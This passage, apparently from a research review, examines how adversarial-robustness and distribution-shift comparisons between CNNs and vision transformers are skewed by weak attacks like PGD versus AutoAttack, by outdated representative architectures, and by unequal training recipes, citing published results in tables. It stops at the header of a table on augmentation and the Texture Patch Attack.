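$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

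where the denominator is the difference between the highest and the third-highest logit. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

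| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Modified training loss, no adversarial training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

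For the model with standard adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other, so a tester could have used any of them. For the model with the modified loss, a tester who used only APGD-CE would have reported 89.48% instead of zero. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB-T didn't fool the model on any image, while Square Attack did much better than the other three attacks.

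The loss appears to matter more than the step size. Across 43 models, replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with APGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points when both used cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by another 5.5 points on average.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses the same four parts. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, calls Croce and Hein's evaluation the "gold standard".

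### A gap that widens as the attack gets stronger

Bai and colleagues tested adversarially trained models with five attacks of increasing strength. All the models had trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 4/255, and the tests used the same budget on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. ReLU and GELU are activation functions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
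|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 34.19 | 32.47 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 41.03 | 40.34 | 40.32 | 35.50 |
| Lead of DeiT-S over ResNet-50 with ReLU | −0.27 | 5.25 | 6.84 | 7.87 | 8.06 | 9.09 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.98 | 40.28 | 40.27 | 35.51 |

The DeiT-S transformer's lead over the ReLU ResNet-50 grew from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 8.1 under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD-5 overstated the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 12.3 points and DeiT-S's by 8.5. PGD-5 alone would have ranked the two models correctly but understated the gap by more than two fifths. If the true lead had been only 3 points, the same overestimates would have put the ResNet-50 ahead.

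This is the opposite of what happened with T2T-ViT-14, whose lead over several CNNs was due to the weaker attack. A weak attack can hide a gap or create one, and it doesn't always favour transformers, so readers can't tell which way to correct a study's result just from knowing that it used weak attacks.

The last row of the table shows ResNet-50 after Bai and colleagues replaced its ReLU activations with GELU and repeated the adversarial training. ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, level with DeiT-S, so DeiT-S's earlier lead did not come from self-attention. The two models differed by at most 0.06 points under each of the five attacks, far less than the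 sampling error of about 0.2 points on each figure.

Bai and colleagues argue that the kink in ReLU weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients to construct its attacks. If so, the ReLU network really was less robust, and AutoAttack measured its weakness more fully than PGD did. A stronger attack gives a better estimate of the robustness gap between two trained models, but it can't identify the cause. Bai and colleagues needed a second CNN with a different activation function to do that.

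### The budget as part of the attack

A larger perturbation budget also makes an attack stronger, since it permits every change that a smaller one does and more. This can erase a gap between models. Among Bai and colleagues' ordinarily trained models, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8% at ε = 0.001, but both had 0% at ε = 4/255.

With no perturbation, the gap between two models is the difference in their clean accuracy, here 0.1 points. The gap closes when the budget is large enough that both models fail on every input. Any difference in robustness shows up between these extremes, and the budget at which it is largest depends on the models. For ordinarily trained networks, that budget is well below one grey level. For the adversarially trained networks of Bai and colleagues, both models still had measurable accuracy at 4/255.

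A weak attack is especially misleading when the perturbation budget is large. If AutoAttack reduces two models' accuracy to zero at 4/255, but a weaker attack leaves one at 2% and the other at 6%, the four-point gap reflects only the weaker attack's failures. Aldahdooh and colleagues found differences of less than two points between their models under PGD-10 at 4/255, and these may well have the same cause.

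Plotting robust accuracy over many budgets avoids having to choose a single one. To draw this curve, Liu and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. The curve then shows, for any ε, the share of images that need a larger budget. If the attack is weak, the whole curve is too high.

### How common weak evaluations have been

The best evidence comes from retests of published defences, which are methods intended to make a model robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last, which was tested on handwritten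 digits. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which target the specific mechanism of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas and broke every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack that worked against an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

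Croce and Hein applied one fixed procedure to many models, so their survey gives the best idea of how large the errors were. Of 49 models without random components, 48 had a lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The developers of the one exception had run PGD with 180 restarts and 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result.

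The median drop across the 49 models was about 3.9 points, close to the 4.3 points that separated DeiT-S from ResNet-50 at ε = 0.001. Even a typical error could therefore decide a comparison of architectures if it affected only one of the two models. Some errors did reverse rankings. A model trained with adversarial interpolation had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5% for a model trained with additional data. Under AutoAttack, the first fell to 36.45% and the second only to 59.53%.

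These figures probably exaggerate the risk for comparisons between CNNs and transformers. Many of the defences contained components that obstruct gradients, which an ordinary ResNet or ViT does not have, and their developers had an interest in high scores. The adversarially trained models of Bai and colleagues are a closer parallel. For those models, PGD-100 overstated robust accuracy by 4.8 to 5.9 points.

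### Whether attack evaluations have become reliable

New defences still fail in much the same way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break. It counts adversarial training among the few methods that hold up, though with limits such as a loss of clean accuracy.

*AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that ranks gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarize its results for 102 attacks on nine models. They name three common faults in how researchers test attacks. Studies use different models and measures of success, software libraries contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some attacks get far more computation than others.

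AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes through the network. For each image, it records the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found. These minimums form a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, and an attack's optimality score depends on how close its curve comes to that one. A score of 100% means no attack in the collection did better at any budget, but all 102 attacks might have missed the true minimum.

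On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two studies can therefore both report using APGD with the same budget but run attacks of very different strength. Readers can't tell this from the attack's name, which is one reason to ask for the code.

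An attack can also look strong because researchers have tried it only on easy targets. Djilani and colleagues tested LGV, a black-box attack that prepares its images on substitute models. It succeeded on 87.39% of images against an ordinary model but on only 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020. Anyone who measured the second model's robustness with LGV alone would have concluded that it was almost invulnerable.

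### Checks that reveal a weak attack

Several checks that take little compute can show that an attack is failing. Most of those below come from Carlini and colleagues' checklist, and some are also among Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of masked gradients.

| Check | Sign that the attack is too weak |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Robust accuracy falls further |
| Restart from other random points | More images become misclassified |
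| Compare PGD with FGSM | FGSM succeeds more often |
| Increase the budget | The attack doesn't succeed more often |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Some images still survive |
| Try random noise or a gradient-free attack | It succeeds on images where the gradient-based attack failed |

The fifth check works because no model can resist an unlimited attacker. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey, so the model can only guess. If the model still classifies some pictures correctly after an attack with that budget, the attack is too weak.

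An attack can overestimate robust accuracy even when adding more steps barely changes the result. In the results of Bai and colleagues, going from 50 to 100 PGD steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so PGD had practically converged. AutoAttack still lowered each model's robust accuracy by about five more points, a gap that only a different kind of attack revealed. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend running a varied set of attacks rather than several nearly identical ones.

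Even the full list of five warning signs is inconclusive, because some defences that add random noise mask their gradients without showing these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

Pintor and colleagues automated part of this work. They identified six ways an attack can fail and wrote an indicator for each, which monitors the attack as it runs. One indicator checks whether the best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, which would mean the attack stopped too early. Another checks whether the attack found a successful adversarial example but returned a later, unsuccessful one.

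That second failure turned out to be a widespread programming error. The PGD code in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image the attack reached rather than the best one. An image could count as robust even though an earlier step of the attack had caused a misclassification. Storing the best result during the run fixes this. Pintor and colleagues caution that a run that triggers no alarms rules out only the known failures, just as software can pass all its tests and still contain bugs.

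### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It uses a fixed amount of computation, and some models need more to be tested accurately. On their version of k-winners-take-all, Square Attack left 20.44% robust accuracy with its usual 5,000 queries and a single run. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The standard settings were enough to show that the model was weak, but they still greatly overstated its robustness.

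AutoAttack also can't adapt to an unfamiliar mechanism. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and they conclude that adaptive attacks require a person to study the model. Croce and Hein themselves had to modify AutoAttack to average 20 gradients at each step for defences with random components. Pintor and colleagues point out another problem with testing a second model on images that AutoAttack produced against the first. When AutoAttack fails on the first model, it returns the original image, so the second model is not attacked on that image.

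These problems are probably minor for ordinary CNNs and transformers, which have no random components or deliberate obstacles to gradients. The threat model is a more important limit for this comparison. AutoAttack, as these studies use it, makes small changes across the whole image, so a high score does not show that a model can resist an attack such as Patch-Fool, which makes large changes within one small square.

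## When early designs stand in for a whole family of architectures

Even with the strongest attack, a researcher can't assume that other CNNs would score much the same as ResNet-50, or that other transformers would score much the same as the first ViT. Later designs often differ more from ResNet-50 or ViT than those two models differ from each other.

### Errors in either direction

Pinto and colleagues tested thirteen models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet categories. Comparisons among just four of them can lead to very different conclusions. The table gives each model's accuracy and the lead in percentage points. BiT-R50x1 is a ResNet-50 with BiT's modifications.

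| | Against ViT-B/16 (18.2%) | Against Swin-B (45.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 (27.3%) | CNN leads by 9.2 | Transformer leads by 17.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B (48.6%) | CNN leads by 30.5 | CNN leads by 3.6 |

Using an old CNN to represent all CNNs makes transformers look more robust by comparison than they are, and using an old transformer has the opposite effect. Comparing two old designs doesn't solve the problem, because one may lag further behind its successors than the other.

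The claim that one family is more robust can also mean different things. Someone choosing a model wants to know which family has the most robust model available, so the comparison should use each family's strongest recent design. To study the effect of self-attention, a researcher instead needs two networks that differ in little else. Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT serves neither purpose, because both have stronger successors and they differ in almost every part.

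### Newer models under distribution shift

Pinto and colleagues objected that earlier studies had drawn their conclusions before ConvNeXt existed, and that some had weakened one family of architectures by training both in similar ways. They therefore left the training recipes unmodified and used public checkpoints, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on ImageNet. They left out DeiT because Swin performed better.

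The table gives accuracy in per cent for nine of the models. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 25 | 74.03 | 10.97 | 39.87 | 62.70 | 27.34 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 78.16 | 30.84 | 47.57 | 67.12 | 35.08 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.53 | 52.63 | 62.46 | 75.43 | 48.64 |
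| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.29 | 58.23 | 64.57 | 76.77 | 50.08 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.58 | 61.11 | 66.01 | 77.20 | 52.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.01 | 24.17 | 43.15 | 66.25 | 18.18 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.38 | 47.08 | 61.54 | 74.28 | 45.96 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.71 | 49.72 | 59.63 | 74.74 | 45.07 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.83 | 59.52 | 64.24 | 76.65 | 48.87 |

Among the newest designs, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-XL scores 61.11% on ImageNet-A, ahead of the transformer Swin-L at 59.52%, and it also comes first on the other three shifted test sets. Comparing only the earlier ViT-L/16 and BiT-R50x1 would seem to give overwhelming evidence for transformers, because ViT-L/16 leads by 36 points on ImageNet-A.

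However, ConvNeXt-XL is much larger than Swin-L. ConvNeXt-L is almost exactly Swin-L's size, and it leads by 0.3 points on ImageNet-R, 0.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, but trails by 1.3 on ImageNet-A. These results are better evidence for Pinto and colleagues' own conclusion, that there is no clear winner, than for a claim that CNNs have overtaken transformers.

They also tested the common explanation that self-attention leads a network to use better features. In one experiment, they joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that the digit 0 always came with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. A network could learn the task from either half. After training, they replaced one half at random. With random photographs, every model except ViT-L/16 stayed above 99.6% accuracy, and ViT-L/16 fell only to 95.7%. With random digits, all the models dropped to roughly 50%, no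 better than guessing. Both families had learned the simple digit and ignored the photograph, even though self-attention can draw on the whole image.

In another test, Pinto and colleagues measured reliance on backgrounds by comparing accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and from a random class. The difference was 7.0 points for BiT-R50x1, 4.0 to 4.5 for the transformers and 2.9 to 3.6 for the ConvNeXts. The ConvNeXts relied on backgrounds least, even though they don't use self-attention. If the older BiT-R50x1 had been the only CNN in the test, self-attention would have seemed to reduce that reliance.

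The texture test used images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and counted how often a model chose the class of the shape. ViT-L/16 did best by far, at 47.2%, followed by BiT-R152x4 at 37.2% and ConvNeXt-XL at 37.0%. Swin-L, the newer of the two transformers, reached only 30.1%, slightly below BiT-R50x1 at 31.1%.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. On ordinary ImageNet images, the average mismatch was 1.4 to 1.8 points for the ViTs, 2.3 to 2.9 for the ConvNeXts and 5.5 to 8.4 for the Swins. On ImageNet-R, the Swins had the smallest mismatch, about 2.2 points, and the ViTs had 3.1 and 5.2. The ConvNeXts were between the two kinds of transformer on both test sets, so a study that tested only one kind could have found transformers better or worse calibrated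 than ConvNeXts, depending on which kind it tested.

Pinto and colleagues found a similar tie in detecting images that belong to none of the 1,000 categories. On a standard score where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect, ViT-L/16 reached 90.6, ConvNeXt-XL 90.0 and BiT-R50x1 65.2. Neither family was consistently better at assigning low confidence to its own mistakes.

None of these experiments involved an attacker, so they refute only the argument that transformers must be better under distribution shift because ResNets are worse.

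### How ImageNet-A builds an old design into the test

The 36-point gap on ImageNet-A has a further cause: selecting photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified also lowers the scores of networks that make similar mistakes.

Suppose two models each classify 75% of a set of photographs correctly, and a researcher keeps only the photographs that the first model gets wrong. The first model now scores 0%. The second still scores 75% if its errors are independent of the first's, but it scores 0% if it makes the same errors. Its score on the filtered set therefore depends on how closely its errors match the first model's, as well as on its accuracy.

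The results of Pinto and colleagues fit this pattern. ViT-B/16 leads BiT-R50x1 by 4.0 points on ImageNet, 3.6 on ImageNet-V2 and 3.3 on ImageNet-R, and trails it on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNet-A it leads by 13.2 points. BiT-R50x1 is not the network that ImageNet-A's creators used to select the images, but it has nearly the same structure. The bias is also fragile, since a different way of resizing and cropping the test images is enough to raise BiT-R50x1 to 26.89%, ahead of ViT-B/16.

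Pinto and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A is not a fair test for comparing ResNets with any other architecture. It is more useful for comparing ConvNeXt with Swin, because its creators did not use either model to select the photographs. Any remaining bias would probably count against ConvNeXt, which was developed from ResNet.

### Which parts of the design matter

If ConvNeXt can match Swin without self-attention, some of the transformers' earlier advantage must have come from other parts of the design. Bai and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that a self-attention-like architecture was the key to accuracy under distribution shift. In a 2022 follow-up, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues argued the opposite. They added features of transformers to ResNets one at a time.

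They started from four variants of ResNet with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of the feature maps separately and so need little computation. They trained every model for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe and kept its computation close to that of DeiT-S. The four variants had about the same clean accuracy as DeiT-S (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8%), but they were worse on Stylized-ImageNet, at 10.6% to 12.9% against 16.2%. Three changes then closed the gap:

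- They replaced the first layers with one that cuts the image into separate patches, as ViT does. Patches of 4 × 4 pixels made little difference. With 16 × 16 patches, one variant rose from 10.6% to 17.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, though its clean accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.
- They enlarged the 3 × 3 filters to as much as 13 × 13, so that each layer takes in more of the image. Accuracy generally improved but levelled off at the largest sizes.
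- They reduced the activation and normalization layers in each block from three of each to one of each. Position mattered a great deal. In one variant, keeping only the second activation gave 80.1% clean accuracy, and keeping only the first gave 67.8%.

With all three changes, each variant beat DeiT-S on all four shifted test sets. The best reached 20.2% on Stylized-ImageNet and 48.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 16.2% and 41.9% for DeiT-S. So self-attention was not necessary for the advantage that Bai and colleagues had attributed to it.

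Some of these changes affect accuracy differently under attack. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) varied the parts of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and measured accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 on all 50,000 ImageNet test images. The original network had an accuracy of 30.6%.

Letting neighbouring pieces of an image share pixels helped more than cutting it into separate patches. Separate 4 × 4 patches raised accuracy to 31.7%, while a first stage of overlapping convolutions that shrinks the image more gradually raised it to 33.1%. Moving the 4 × 4 patches closer together, so that they overlapped, steadily raised accuracy to 33.2%.

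Peng and colleagues found that removing activations from a block lowered accuracy. Averaged over all positions, accuracy was 30.4% with three activations, 29.0% with two and 24.8% with one. These averages may understate the accuracy of the best arrangement, since position mattered strongly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Smooth activation functions helped, consistent with the earlier GELU result. Accuracy was 33.1% with GELU and 34.1% with SiLU, a similar function.

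A network's proportions also mattered. Peng and colleagues divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged the result over all stages but the last. The best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's ratio is 32, so it is too wide and shallow by this measure. They built a new network with better proportions, a convolutional first stage, SiLU and a component that reweights channels. After full adversarial training, the new network had 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters. This gain of 9.2 points within one family is as large as DeiT-S's lead over the ReLU ResNet-50 in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

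Wang and colleagues saw gains under distribution shift mainly from 16 × 16 patches, which Peng and colleagues did not test. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared these patches with a ConvStem, which replaces them with four overlapping convolutional layers. After 300 epochs of adversarial training, a small ViT had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 with the ordinary patches and 48.1% with a ConvStem. Large separate patches therefore appear to help under distribution shift and hurt under attack, at least after adversarial training.

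Singh and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of self-attention. Their isotropic ConvNeXt cuts the image into the same patches as ViT and has the same sequence of equally sized blocks, but uses depthwise convolutions in place of self-attention. With ordinary patches, self-attention made almost no difference: the isotropic ConvNeXt kept 44.2% accuracy under attack and ViT kept 44.0%. When both used a ConvStem, self-attention added about two points, with ViT at 48.1% and the isotropic ConvNeXt at 45.9%. An ordinary ConvNeXt of similar size, which shrinks its feature maps from stage to stage, kept 48.6% even without a ConvStem. In these experiments, how a network reduces the image mattered at least as much as whether it used self-attention.

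### Adversarially trained modern designs

Debenedetti and colleagues recommended switching from CNNs to vision transformers to improve robustness. Their evidence is strong when the comparison is with older CNNs. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the transformer XCiT-S12 had 41.8% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50 with GELU and 38.1% for a WideResNet with more than twice as many parameters as XCiT-S12. But they also used the same recipe to train a ConvNeXt, a newer CNN about the size of XCiT-S12, and it reached 44.4%, the best result among their small models.

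The choice of transformer mattered too. DeiT-S kept 37.9% accuracy, 2.4 points more than the GELU ResNet-50, while XCiT-S12 led the ResNet by 6.3 points. In a preliminary test on 100 ImageNet categories, the two transformers' accuracies differed by more than 21 points under the first attack in AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues class XCiT as a hybrid of convolutional networks and transformers, so it does not represent transformers in general very well.

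Liu and colleagues concluded from their 55 models that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. They attributed the success of Swin, their best architecture, to its combination of self-attention and a hierarchy of stages. ConvNeXt has such a hierarchy but no self-attention. When Singh and colleagues compared Liu's base-size versions of the two on 5,000 images, robust accuracy was 56.2% for Swin-B and 55.8% for ConvNeXt-B, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 0.7 points on each figure.

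RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with standard attacks. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that in 2024, WideResNets held the top places for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its 100-category counterpart, while transformer-based models led on ImageNet. They suspected that vision transformers had lacked data, and trained them on a mixture of real images and 50 million synthetic ones.

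Their largest ViT reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, 3.9 points above the previous best model trained on the same synthetic images. But it trained for 10,000 epochs, compared with 2,000 for the earlier model. When each model trained for 2,000 epochs, a smaller ViT reached 71.3%, an ordinary WideResNet 70.7%, and a WideResNet improved with Peng and colleagues' principles 71.1%. An even larger WideResNet from another group reached 73.7% after 10,000 epochs on better synthetic data.

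WideResNet dates from 2016, and Wu and colleagues trained no ConvNeXt. Their result shows that a ViT can beat the CNN that had dominated this test, which is all their title claims. It doesn't show that transformers beat modern CNNs on small images. Singh and colleagues made a limited comparison of that kind by adapting ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without synthetic data. Their largest ConvNeXt kept 58.2% and the largest XCiT 57.6%, while on CIFAR-100 the XCiT led 35.1% to 34.2%.

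The next table shows the highest robust accuracy (%) that Singh and colleagues list for ImageNet and Wu and colleagues list for CIFAR. All the ImageNet models were trained against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. Singh and colleagues also tested them against two kinds of change not used in training, one limited by an L2 budget and the other by an L1 budget. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an L1 budget limits the sum of the changes' absolute sizes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

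| Test | Parameters | Best CNN | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Under 30 million | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, 50.2 | ViT-S with ConvStem, 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | About 40 to 50 million | ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem, 52.4 | ViT-M with ConvStem, 48.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Over 80 million | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 56.3 | Swin-B, 56.2 |
| ImageNet, L2 budget of 2 | Over 80 million | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 50.1 | ViT-B with ConvStem, 56.3 |
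| ImageNet, L1 budget of 75 | Over 80 million | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem, 24.8 | ViT-B, 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Over 250 million | WideResNet-94-16, 73.7 | ViT-L/2, 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Over 250 million | WideResNet-70-16, 42.7 | ViT-L/2, 44.1 |

ConvNeXt is the most robust of the small and medium models on ImageNet at the perturbation budget used in training, and is level with Swin at the next size up. ViT is the most robust against L1 and L2 attacks, which weren't used in training, and leads by a small margin on CIFAR. Because these comparisons use the best available models, which were trained differently, they can guide the choice of a model but can't establish whether architecture caused the differences.

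Testing only an old CNN would have missed most of this variety. Among the models in Singh and colleagues' list that use about 4 to 5 billion operations per image, CNNs range from 33.2% for a ResNet-50 to 50.2% for ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, and every small transformer falls between those two figures. Better training explains part of that range, but a study that used the ResNet-50 as its only CNN would have ranked all of these transformers above CNNs as a family.

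### What counts as the same size

Larger models are usually more robust after adversarial training. After 50 epochs of the same training, Singh and colleagues' ViT-S reached 39.2% robust accuracy, while their ViT-B, which has four times as many parameters, reached 50.0%. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could produce a bigger gap than most gaps attributed to architecture.

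Researchers commonly match models by their number of parameters. Pinto and colleagues object that this number is a poor indicator of what a network can do. In their example, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have nearly equal parameter counts but need about 15 and 61 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image. A transformer applies the same weights to every patch, and a 224 × 224-pixel image contains 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels or 196 of 16 × 16 pixels. The smaller patches therefore require roughly four times as much computation with practically the same weights.

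Adding parameters can also do little to improve accuracy. BiT-R152x4 has four times as many parameters as BiT-R152x2, but in Pinto and colleagues' main test it was only 0.2 points more accurate on clean images and was 0.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. ConvNeXt-B, with less than a tenth of BiT-R152x4's parameters, was 15 points more accurate than it on ImageNet-R.

Pinto and colleagues looked for a better measure of capacity among formulas for predicting how well a network will perform on new data. They tried two calculated from the network's weights, and neither ranked models from different families sensibly. One gave 0.04 for a Swin-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and −315 for a Swin-B without that pre-training, although the architecture was identical.

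They suggest that someone with limited memory and computing power should simply compare the best models that fit those limits. Parameters then matter because they take up memory, and GFLOPs because they take time. Two models can differ much more on one measure than on the other. Wu and colleagues stress that their smaller ViT has a third of the parameters of WideResNet-70-16, but it needs more than half the computation (21.9 GFLOPs against 38.8). In Singh and colleagues' medium group, ConvNeXt-S with a ConvStem has 27% more parameters than ViT-M with a ConvStem but needs only 5% more computation.

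Matching two models on parameter count or compute is only a first step in explaining a gap in their robustness. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are both CNNs with similar parameter counts (25 and 28.6 million) and compute (4.1 and 4.5 GFLOPs), yet they differ greatly as representatives of that family.

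## Retrained models, official checkpoints and unequal training

After choosing a good representative of each family, a researcher must decide which weights to test. Official checkpoints are usually accurate because their developers refined the training recipe, but a CNN and a transformer are rarely trained with the same one. Retraining both models with a shared recipe can remove that difference. However, the recipe may work well for one architecture and badly for the other, in which case the badly trained model may not represent its architecture fairly.

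### Why researchers retrain models

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of architecture need models trained with the same recipe, but public checkpoints seldom share one. They may also need a version that nobody has released, such as an adversarially trained one. Many therefore train their own models and shorten the recipe to save compute.

Shorter training can save a lot of time. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) presents three training recipes for an unmodified ResNet-50. The longest, A1, runs for 600 epochs and takes 110 hours on four GPUs. The shortest, A3, runs for 100 epochs on smaller images and takes 15 hours. A3 still reaches 78.1% clean accuracy, compared with 80.4% for A1 and 76.1% for the older torchvision weights.

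A3 works much worse for DeiT-S, whose clean accuracy is 73.8% with A3 and 79.8% with DeiT's own recipe. A researcher who trained both models with A3 to save compute would find the CNN 4.3 points more accurate. With the older torchvision weights for the CNN and the original DeiT weights for the transformer, the transformer is 3.7 points ahead.

Wightman and colleagues describe the problem with a simple formula:

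$$\text{accuracy}=f(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{N})$$

where 𝒜 is the architecture, 𝒯 the training recipe and 𝒩 the noise in the measurement. Ideally, each architecture would get the recipe that is best for it, but nobody can search through all possible recipes. With a shared recipe, the measured gap also depends on how far that recipe is from the best one for each model.

They tested this by putting considerable effort into a separate training recipe for each model, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S. Both recipes run for 300 epochs with the same batch size. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

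| Recipe | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DeiT-S, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet-V2 | DeiT-S, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| T2, tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2 | 80.4 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

In these ImageNet tests, which involved no attacks, ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by 0.3 points with A2 but trails it by 1.2 points with T2, so a study with only one recipe would have reported a ranking that depended on which recipe was used. Part of this could be chance. Across 100 ResNet-50 training runs with A2, each from a different random start, clean accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. ResNet-50's lead is therefore only about twice the typical difference between two runs, while DeiT-S's lead is much too large to be noise.

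### Moving a transformer's recipe to a CNN

Bai and colleagues wanted a CNN and a transformer that matched in size and clean accuracy. They trained DeiT-S for 100 epochs, a standard length for a ResNet, instead of the usual 300. To avoid regularizing the shorter run too heavily, they also dropped random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation from DeiT's recipe. The model reached 76.8% clean accuracy, close to the 76.9% of their ResNet-50.

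The study calls this a unified training setup, but at the start the two recipes had little in common except their length. ResNet-50 used no strong augmentation and was trained with SGD, an optimizer with one learning rate for all weights. DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size to each weight, and used three strong augmentations: RandAugment, which distorts an image at random; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. The useful part of the study was the next step, which applied parts of the DeiT recipe to ResNet-50 to see which gaps would close.

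One of these gaps appeared under the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes four textured patches onto an image, together covering up to 10% of it. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Since the two models had nearly the same size and clean accuracy, the 28-point difference looked like strong evidence that transformers are more robust. ResNet-50 was then retrained with every combination of the three augmentations.

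| Model and augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Texture Patch Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
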